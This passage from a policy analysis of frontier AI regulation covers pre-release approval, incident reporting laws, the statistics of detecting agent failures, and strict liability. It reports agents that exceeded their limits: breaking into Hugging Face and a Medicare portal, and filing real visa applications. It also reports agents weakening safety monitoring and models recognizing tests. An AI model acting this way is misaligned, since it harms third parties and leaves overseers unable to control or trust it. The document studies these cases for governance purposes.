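| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary, up to 30 days | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Mandatory, before release | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | Independent, twice a year | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Under negotiation | Yes, with a challenge in federal court |
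| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Independent, at regular intervals | Yes, above a threshold of harm |

The House draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Both CAISI's powers and the draft's override of state laws would be provisional, ending after three years.

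Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block models it considers unsafe. Developers would also have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text.

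The most important detail may be who bears the burden of proof in court. A hedged finding will rarely be enough to block a model if the government must show that the model is dangerous, but it could keep the model off the market indefinitely if the developer must show that it is safe.

The Senate talks have since stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that the committee would take no action before the November election. Cruz, who chairs it, said any formal drafting session would have to take place between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

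Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reported on October 18 that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model poses a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the company and its models. The company could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not affect their independence.

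A high threshold keeps the government out of ordinary product decisions and reserves the power to block for harms that later withdrawal could not undo. The agent in the running example, which might cause $50 million of harm a year, would stay on the market, and its victims would have to rely on liability law. Because the threshold covers only the size of the harm, a workable law would also have to specify how likely the harm must be. Almost any frontier model has some small chance of helping someone cause a disaster.

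### For and against approval before release

The case for requiring approval in advance is strongest where withdrawal would come too late. Before release, nobody depends on the model and its weights are still private, so a refusal causes less disruption than it would at any later point. Requiring approval also gives developers a reason to invent more convincing tests. Bressman, writing about Doctronic, argues that the risks of medical AI "must be measured before deployment, not discovered after harm occurs", and proposes licensing such systems much as states license doctors. He objects to companies that set their own benchmarks and promise to study performance later. Utah's office replies that companies may propose benchmarks but regulators have to approve them.

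The main objection is that, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, there are no accepted methods for evaluating some risks, such as loss of control or the ability of AI to improve itself. Without them, a regulator may approve dangerous models on the basis of uninformative tests, or refuse harmless ones for fear of blame. Khan also compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for startups that want to compete with the largest developers. And approval before release does not prevent harm that happens earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

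The lack of good measurements is also a reason to be cautious about release, so the objection does not settle which error is worse. It does count against making a single yes-or-no decision based on tests alone. For most harms, a regulator would learn more from a limited, closely supervised release than from another month of testing. But the regulator has to decide about irreversible harms before any release, even if the evidence is poor.

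Any such law also needs a rule for evaluations that aren't finished on time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, as Khan describes it, the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. If the agency were understaffed, the public would then bear the uncertainty. If the developer had to wait instead, it would bear the burden of the agency's delays. A compromise would let the developer serve a limited number of customers from its own servers after the deadline, but require it to keep the weights private until the evaluation was finished.

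## Duties to monitor and report after deployment

When a regulator lets an agent operate despite incomplete evidence that it is safe, duties to monitor and report require the developer or deployer to track what it does afterward. In a repeating cycle, the company collects data on the agent's behavior, detects a failure, decides whether the law requires a report, notifies the authorities if so, corrects the fault, and revises its original judgment that the agent was safe enough.

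Detecting an incident can take longer than reporting it. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

### How long detection takes

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and a monitor (a person or program that reviews its work) catches a share *d* of the failures. The probability that a task produces a detected failure is then *pd*, so the first detection comes after 1/(*pd*) tasks on average. If the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 20% of failures, the average is 1/(0.0001 × 0.2), or 50,000 tasks.

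| Failure rate | Average tasks until first detection | Time at a million tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 18 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500,000 | 6 months |
| 1 in a million | 5 million | 5 years |

In every row, the agent has failed five times on average by the time somebody notices. If each failure costs $50,000, as in the running example, the loss is $250,000, which is tolerable. If each failure could cost $1 billion, a monitor like this is nearly useless. The times are averages, and there is about a 5% chance that the first detection takes three times as long, which in the last row means 15 years.

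Pooling reports can reveal rare failures much sooner. If an agent fails once in every five million tasks and 100 deployers each give it a million tasks a year, a single deployer would see one failure in five years on average and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together, the deployers would see one about every 18 days. The developer or a regulator can connect these cases, but only if the deployers report them.

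False alarms make detection harder. Suppose the monitor also flags one harmless task in 1,000, raising about 1,000 false alarms a year. If the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, there will be 20 real alarms among them, so reviewers will find a real failure in about one alarm in 50. If the agent fails once in a million tasks, they must check about 5,000 false alarms for each real failure, and they will probably stop paying attention long before that.

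A catch rate of 20% may also mean that the monitor always catches one kind of failure and never catches four other, equally common kinds. More use will not reveal those four. An agent might also interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A lack of alerts could therefore mean either that the agent behaved well or that the monitor had stopped working.

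### Revising the judgment of safety

The agent in the running example completed 3,000 test tasks without a failure, but it could still cause harm 1,000 times a year. A year of monitored use can narrow this range. If the monitor catches 20% of failures and finds none in a million tasks, the result is as informative as 200,000 clean tasks under a perfect monitor. By the rule of three, the upper limit then falls to about 15 harmful acts a year.

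Now suppose the monitor finds 20 harmful acts. If the monitor catches 20% of harmful acts, the agent committed about 100, a rate of 0.01%, which is well below the break-even point of 0.04%. If it catches only 2%, the agent committed about 1,000, a rate of 0.1%, and the regulator should withdraw the agent. The regulator therefore needs to know the monitor's catch rate before deciding.

Reviewers can estimate the total number of harmful acts with a method biologists use to count fish, which is to catch some, mark them, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team reviews a year of an AI system's work and finds 20 harmful acts. A second team independently reviews the same work and finds 25, including 5 of the first team's 20. The second team has found a quarter of what the first team found, so its 25 are probably about a quarter of the total, which gives 100. If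 both teams use the same language model to read the transcripts, they will tend to miss the same failures, and the estimate will be too low.

### Deciding what to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It counts both harmful events and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, as incidents.

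In October 2026 three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary guidance that uses a narrower concept, the "control incident". Hoefer explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. An event is not a control incident if an attacker's hidden instructions were the primary cause.

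Another Anthropic case fits this definition. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

The guidance also covers near misses, which matter because they are more common than harmful acts. If an agent does harm once in a million tasks and has 100 near misses for each harmful act, it has a near miss once in 10,000 tasks. A monitor that catches 20% of both will find its first near miss after about 50,000 tasks and its first harmful act after about five million. But engineers have to recognize near misses, and a company that reports many of them may look worse than a competitor that reports none.

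### Reporting duties in force and proposed

Article 72 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 73 also requires them to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. They can file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

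Deployers must tell the developer about serious incidents. The law firm Freshfields notes that if a deployer cannot reach the developer, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the developer's reporting duty. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The 2026 amendments make it less clear when these duties start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments postpone most high-risk duties in the act's Chapter III to December 2027 at the earliest. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX and had a start date of August 2, 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* links the amendments' grace period to monitoring and incident reporting as well. The difference may not matter much in practice, because Chapter III also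 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a developer can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is roughly the EU's term for frontier models. Their developers have had to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the deadlines, along with the updates the code calls for every four weeks and the final report due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

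In the United States, California's SB 53 has required reports since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create a federal duty.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
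| EU, high-risk systems | Death, serious damage, infrastructure disruption, rights violations | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Authority where the incident occurred | Set by national law |
| EU, general-purpose models | Similar, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code; 5 for cybersecurity | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
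| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; injury from loss of control or stolen weights; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Much like California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Like California's, but theft of weights and loss of control count without injury | 72 hours; 24 if life is at risk | Commerce Department; police if life is at risk | $1 million a day |

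Under an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, reports would have gone to the director of CAISI, the federal center that tests frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's reporting rules and its override of state laws would both expire after three years. The override might cover California's and New York's laws.

What triggers a reporting duty matters more than the deadline for reporting. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organization GovAI, California officials said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, though OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered it as a loss of control, since the bill does not require an injury. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during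 training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the serious ones.

A monitoring law aimed at catastrophes will miss nearly everything the agent in the running example does. The agent could cause $50 million of harm a year through many small losses without triggering a report in California, where a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

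How soon an incident is reported also depends on how closely the company monitors its system, because the deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident, becomes aware of it or has reason to believe that it happened. A developer that takes two months to detect a failure but reports it within hours has met every deadline in the table. Shortening a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, while better monitoring could have saved weeks in the Philadelphia case. Deadlines that depend on knowledge may even give companies a reason not to look for incidents, just as the lack of a safe harbor for documented testing can give them a reason not to test.

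### What developers owe under private law

Liability law partly fills this gap because it also covers what a company should have known. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, describes a duty to warn after a sale. A seller must warn if a reasonable company would do so, considering four things:

- whether it knows or should know of a substantial risk of harm
- whether it can identify the people who need the warning and assume they are unaware of the risk
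- whether it can reach them and they can act on the warning
- whether the risk is great enough to justify the cost

The maker of a lawn mower often fails the second and third tests because it does not know who owns its mowers. An AI developer that serves its model through user accounts can email every deployer within an hour. It may not be able to reach strangers an agent could harm, but the deployers can act to protect them. American courts generally do not require a seller to recall a product unless a statute or regulator does, so a warning may satisfy the duty even if the developer could fix the model. Courts in some states have not accepted a general duty to warn after a sale.

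German courts go further and require manufacturers to observe how their products perform in use. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice considered the death of a man riding a Honda motorcycle with a handlebar fairing from another company. It held that a manufacturer's duty can extend to dangers from other companies' accessories. An AI developer could face a similar duty for the tools and plug-ins that deployers connect to its agent. But the duty to act on what the company learns has limits. In 2008 the same court held that a maker of electric nursing beds did not have to pay for refitting them, because a warning was normally enough.

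The American and German duties depend on carelessness, but liability under the EU's product liability directive does not. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under its control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers always has that control. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer update the copies that others have downloaded, so its responsibility for later changes shrinks.

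Liability under the directive gives a developer a reason to monitor even without a reporting law, because the developer must pay for defects it failed to notice. It owes this compensation only to the private individuals whom the directive protects.

### Reporting in practice

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there is little public evidence of what the reports have achieved. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state some means of checking their claims. The study concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how incoming reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape the law for years. Some contributors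 to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state is due to start publishing anonymized annual summaries in January 2027, so the public cannot yet compare companies' reports with the findings of journalists and researchers.

Most of what outsiders know comes from voluntary disclosures. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. We can't tell much from this count about how OpenAI compares with its competitors, because a company that searches its logs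 carefully will have more cases to publish than one that does not, and nobody knows how many each has missed.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The American laws in the table would not have helped, because they require reports to American officials, and a breach without injuries would probably not have to be reported in California or New York. Article 73 does require reports to go to the country where the incident occurred.

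In older industries, mandatory reporting has not ended underreporting. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices.

Medical device manufacturers already had to report adverse events, and many still report them late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between 2019 and 2022. Manufacturers had filed 71% of them within the required 30 days and about 9% after more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates. The study covered only reported events, so it does not show how many went unreported.

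Car companies have had similar problems, even though their vehicles record data automatically. In August 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports on crashes involving automated driving features, which were due within one or five days, had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. Cruise filed its false report to federal investigators on time but left out the most important fact.

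Losses compound at each step. If a monitor catches 20% of failures, engineers recognize half of those as reportable, and the company reports half of those, only 5% of failures reach the regulator. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, the regulator then receives its first report after an average of 200,000 tasks and 20 failures. At the 1% reporting rate from the hospital study, it would take a million tasks and 100 failures.

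### Candor and self-incrimination

An incident report, like a test report, can become evidence against the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that a candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and that a claimant, regulator or prosecutor wants the same information.

Suppose an incident report would help victims recover an extra $45 million from the developer. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody else discovers the incident and the developer pays the $45 million plus a fine. Silence is cheaper unless the fine exceeds $180 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would make reporting cheaper only if the chance of discovery were at least about 98%.

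The FRONTIER Act's daily fine could reach $180 million after 180 days without a report, if the bill covered the incident. But a daily fine gives a company that has already missed the deadline another reason to keep quiet, since coming forward after 100 days could cost it $100 million in fines alone. A regulator can avoid this by reducing the fine when a company reports late but before anyone else finds the problem, much as the EPA does for companies that disclose their own violations.

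The Trump administration has tried both threats and leniency. After the visa incident, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded on October 9, 2026 that companies disclose incidents immediately. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, quotes its warning that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". The task force did not specify the consequences, and legal experts told Eastland that existing law might be too weak to support them. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15, but did assign Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to build a system for companies to warn the government.

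On November 12 the task force changed its approach. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer, because older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. This account comes from one unnamed official, since the meeting was not public. Constantin, citing the administration's statement, describes a discussion about protecting banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers that report attacks, so it is unclear how much of the protection would extend to AI developers.

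Even a generous offer of leniency would have limits. Federal agencies can waive their own penalties, but a recommendation from the White House does not stop victims or state attorneys general from suing. Companies may also doubt how long the leniency will last. A week before the meeting, the Justice Department had announced a group to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The group is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). A company's lawyers will want to know whether information it gives the Force can reach enforcement officials.

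Congress could offer firmer protection. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbor from liability that arises from participating in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. Because the company has already paid, the deposit gives it a reason to report rather than stay silent, but a regulator still has to notice bad faith to keep the money.

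### Aviation's protected reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting program. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. The program has received more than two million reports.

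A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has not committed another in the past five years, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so few people injured in a crash are worse off because of it. The reports are good for finding new dangers but not for estimating how common they are, because nobody knows how many pilots do not report.

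Near misses involving AI agents would suit a similar system. Removing names would work less well, because there are few frontier developers and a detailed description of an agent's behavior may identify its maker. Pilots also report as individuals, and their own lives depend on fixing the problem. The closest equivalent at an AI company is an engineer who notices a failure that managers would prefer to ignore. DLA Piper notes that the Great American AI Act would protect employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations of AI-related federal law. However, many near misses violate no law.

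### What protection costs victims

Keeping reports of actual harm out of court is harder to justify than keeping out reports of near misses. Suppose an agent has caused $50 million of harm, and victims recover $5 million without the developer's incident report but all $50 million with it. If the law excludes the report, the victims of a developer that would have reported anyway recover $45 million less, but more developers report and repair their agents. Each additional developer that does so spares next year's victims $45 million of uncompensated harm.

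If 90% of developers would report with protection, victims as a group gain only if fewer than 45% would have reported without it. Above 45%, protection mostly rewards developers for reports they would have made anyway. Strong penalties for concealment raise the share who would report without protection, so the better a mandatory system works, the weaker the case for protecting those who comply with it. Protection also leaves people who have already been harmed worse off, while the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be harmed later.

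Lawmakers can reduce this problem by protecting the analysis and leaving the facts available. After a plane crash, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, but courts generally admit factual reports by its investigators. Families can use those facts and hire their own experts. An equivalent rule for AI would protect a developer's candid explanation of why its agent failed, but not the agent's logs. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve would help ensure that the logs still exist when claimants need them. American evidence rules already protect companies that make repairs after an incident, because a claimant generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the product was defective.

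Secrecy can deprive victims of more than one document. For about two decades, the FDA let manufacturers of some medical devices file summaries of malfunctions and injuries in a database that the public could not see, so doctors and patients chose devices without this information. The records the agency released in 2019 covered about 5.7 million incidents.

The duties in the table above likewise require reports to governments, not to the people harmed. Someone whose files disappear may never learn that an AI agent deleted them, and so will not sue. A legislature that keeps incident reports confidential could still require the developer to tell each identifiable victim what happened, when, and which company's agent did it.

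## Strict liability for harm nobody could rule out beforehand

A victim who knows which agent deleted their files can still lose a negligence case if the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays anyway, so the court does not have to decide how safe the agent was.

The developer then has to weigh the uncertainty itself. Suppose the developer in the running example thinks its agent is equally likely to do harm once in 10,000 tasks or once in 1,000, so that it will owe either $5 million or $50 million a year. A precaution that costs $20 million a year would halve the harm, but would save money only at the higher rate. Without more evidence, the developer does best to skip the precaution and expect to pay $27.5 million. If a test could show which rate is correct, its average cost would fall to $25 million, so it should be willing to spend up to $2.5 million on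 the test. The test is worth much less if the agent recognizes it, even if the result would look good in court.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to look for risks before release. Negligence liability also creates this incentive, but the incentive is weaker when fault is hard to prove.

### Care and scale

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If courts can tell what care was reasonable and whether the company took it, both rules lead to the same precautions. Under negligence, the company takes reasonable care because it then owes nothing. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes, so it takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

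The results differ when victims cannot reliably prove fault. The table shows the case where the agent causes $50 million of harm a year, its upper limit, and the precaution again costs $20 million.

| Rule | Developer pays without the precaution | Developer pays with it | Saving | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Negligence, fault always provable | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | Yes |
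| Negligence, fault provable one time in five | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | No |

The precaution prevents $25 million of harm, so a reasonable company would buy it. But under negligence, the developer gains by buying it only if victims would otherwise win more than 40% of their cases. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" when the relevant choices are known only inside a few companies. This overstates the difficulty, since American claimants can demand internal documents. Still, a 40% success rate is a lot to expect when claimants may need experts to explain a model that its own engineers do not fully understand.

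Shavell's other main result is that negligence gives a company no reason to do less of an activity, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains. Suppose 100,000 of the agent's million tasks are worth $92 each and the other 900,000 are worth $12 each, and the developer collects that value through its prices. Each task causes $50 of harm on average. If victims win one case in five, a task costs the developer an average of only $10 in damages. That is less than any task is worth, so the developer runs them all, and society loses a net $30 million a year.

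Under strict liability, each task costs the developer $50, so it runs only the 100,000 valuable ones. These bring in $9.2 million and cause $5 million of harm. The precaution is no longer worth taking, because it would cost $20 million and prevent only $2.5 million of harm. A judge in a negligence case would rarely ask whether the agent should have done fewer tasks, and would have trouble working out which ones to drop.

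Strict liability can also make victims less careful. People who expect full compensation have less reason to back up their files, for example. Courts can reduce awards to careless victims, but as Shavell points out, that does not make victims consider how much they expose themselves to the risk. This limitation matters less when an AI agent attacks strangers' servers, since the strangers could hardly have avoided the attack by using the internet less.

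### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting. The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a mill owner whose new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The older Restatement (Second), which many courts still use, lists six factors, including whether the activity suits its location and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

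Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has written much of the case for strict liability for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. The paper cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI.

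A developer could use the same example to argue against strict liability. A company that does not notice its agents' attack for a week may have been careless, and negligence law can deal with carelessness. Judge Richard Posner reasoned this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad tank car near Chicago. Careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so the court left the dispute to negligence law. But a developer that argues reasonable care would have prevented an attack helps the claimant prove negligence, while arguing that no amount of care would have helped supports the case for strict liability. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the same problem for deployers of agents.

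The exclusion for activities in common usage may be harder for claimants to overcome. Only a few companies train frontier models, but AI is in everyday use. The comments to the Restatement (Third) treat gas mains and electric wires as common even if a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings in a community. A claimant would reply that the relevant activity is releasing agents that can break into computers, which is unusual, rather than using AI in general. The case could depend on which description the judge accepts.

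Even a claimant who wins that argument may recover little. The Restatement's rule covers physical harm, whereas much of the damage that AI agents do is financial. The harm must also result from the kind of risk that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, and frightening animals is a different kind of risk. If a court classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because of cyberattacks, a patient who received bad medical advice from it would probably still have to prove fault or a defect.

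### The development-risk defense

Product liability requires a defective product, but not an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts have begun to accept that AI systems can be products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its text expressed, and the claimant still had to prove what was wrong with that design.

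In the EU, legal presumptions help claimants prove a defect, but the manufacturer can still escape liability through the development-risk defense. Under Article 11 of the product liability directive, it must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. This must hold from the product's release for as long as the manufacturer controls it. In 1997 the Court of Justice held that the test under the previous directive was the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance or its industry's usual practice.

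The defense matters only after the claimant has established a defect, damage and a causal link. It then shifts back to the victim the risk that nobody could have verified. Suppose 400 of the agent's 1,000 harmful acts in a year come from a flaw that no existing test could reveal. Under the defense, the developer pays $30 million for the other 600 acts, and the victims of the 400 bear $20 million in losses themselves.

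The defense also gives a developer that still controls the agent less reason to fund research into better tests. If somebody invents a test that reveals the flaw, the developer can no longer use the defense for new harm and has to repair the agent or pay up to $20 million more a year. A competitor or a university might do the research anyway.

Courts have disagreed about risks that were known in general but undetectable in the particular product. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the development risks defense in a case about a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a hairline crack. Bottlers knew such cracks occurred, even if they could not find every one. In 2001 the English High Court took a similar view of donated blood that had infected patients with hepatitis C. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court had allowed the defense for donated blood containing HIV. It accepted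 that the blood was defective but reasoned that the available test could not have detected the virus in that donation.

Frontier developers know that their agents may recognize tests and behave differently in real use. Under the German and English approach, disclosing this in a test report would count against the defense, because it shows that the developer knew of the danger. A Dutch developer could cite the same report as evidence that nobody could have found the particular flaw.

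National laws also differ, because the 1985 directive let states abolish the defense. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Germany passed a separate liability law for medicines after the thalidomide disaster, and that law does not allow the defense. The new directive lets states keep such exceptions and create new ones for specific categories of products, provided the new ones are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could therefore try to remove the defense for AI agents alone.

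In a 2004 study for the European Commission, the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, supported the development-risk defense as a way to protect innovation. Companies cannot easily insure against a danger that science has not discovered, and some might not release useful products if they had to pay for the harm. But victims are no better able to insure against an unknown danger, and they do not decide when a product is ready for release.

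### Which proposals are strict

Several American proposals to hold AI companies liable differ in what the claimant must prove, and only some would make a careful developer pay damages.

| Proposal | Who is liable | Harm covered | What the claimant proves besides causation | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Developers | Any injury except defamation | The conduct would be a tort or crime if a person did it, and no user or intermediary was at fault | The system met the human standard of care |
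| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophes only | Nothing about fault or defect | None based on care |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Depends on the claim |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators | Damage from hacking | For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards | Reasonable safeguards |

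H 8052, the Rhode Island bill with the presumption about an AI system's state of mind, would make developers liable for their systems much as employers are liable for employees. An employer pays when an employee carelessly injures someone on the job, however carefully it hired and trained that person. Under the bill as introduced, a developer would pay "regardless of the degree of care" it took if a person who behaved like the system would have committed a tort or crime. A court would judge the single act and could ignore the agent's overall failure rate. For example, if an AI agent deleted a family's photos, the developer would pay if a human assistant who did the same would have been careless.

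H 8052 would give the developer an absolute defense if the system met the standard of care for people who do the same job. It would also excuse a "capabilities failure", in which the system disappoints its user without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person. Both defenses would apply to claims under existing law too. If a developer skipped a cheap test and its agent then made a mistake that a careful accountant could also have made, the client might have had a good negligence claim over the skipped test, but H 8052 would bar it. And if AI systems become much more careful than people, the human standard would excuse failures that a better-made system would have avoided.

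The claimant must also show that carelessness by the user or an intermediary did not cause the harmful conduct. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts, a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. If the partner that built the exercises was careless, the bill would not make Anthropic strictly liable, and the victims would have to sue the partner or prove that Anthropic was at fault.

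The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is the strictest of these proposals. It is a model bill for state legislatures, and it declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to decide the question. The harm must reach one of these levels, and the bill lets victims add up harm over twelve months:

- at least 100 deaths
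- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Each frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount and could then recover shares from the others. Deployers and users would not be liable under the act, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its damages.

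The ARCH Act's threshold leaves out most of the harm discussed so far. If the running example's $50 million a year were all property damage, 20 deployers with the same agent would bring the total to exactly $1 billion, and the developer would owe nothing under the act. With 21 deployers, it would owe $1.05 billion. Victims of harm below the threshold keep their ordinary claims. Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would have used a similar threshold to free developers from liability for the largest disasters.

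The ARCH Act is less clear about models with published weights. Their developers are strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. If a court reads that phrase as a limit, victims of an unforeseeable disaster could not recover under strict liability, just as they cannot when the development-risk defense applies.

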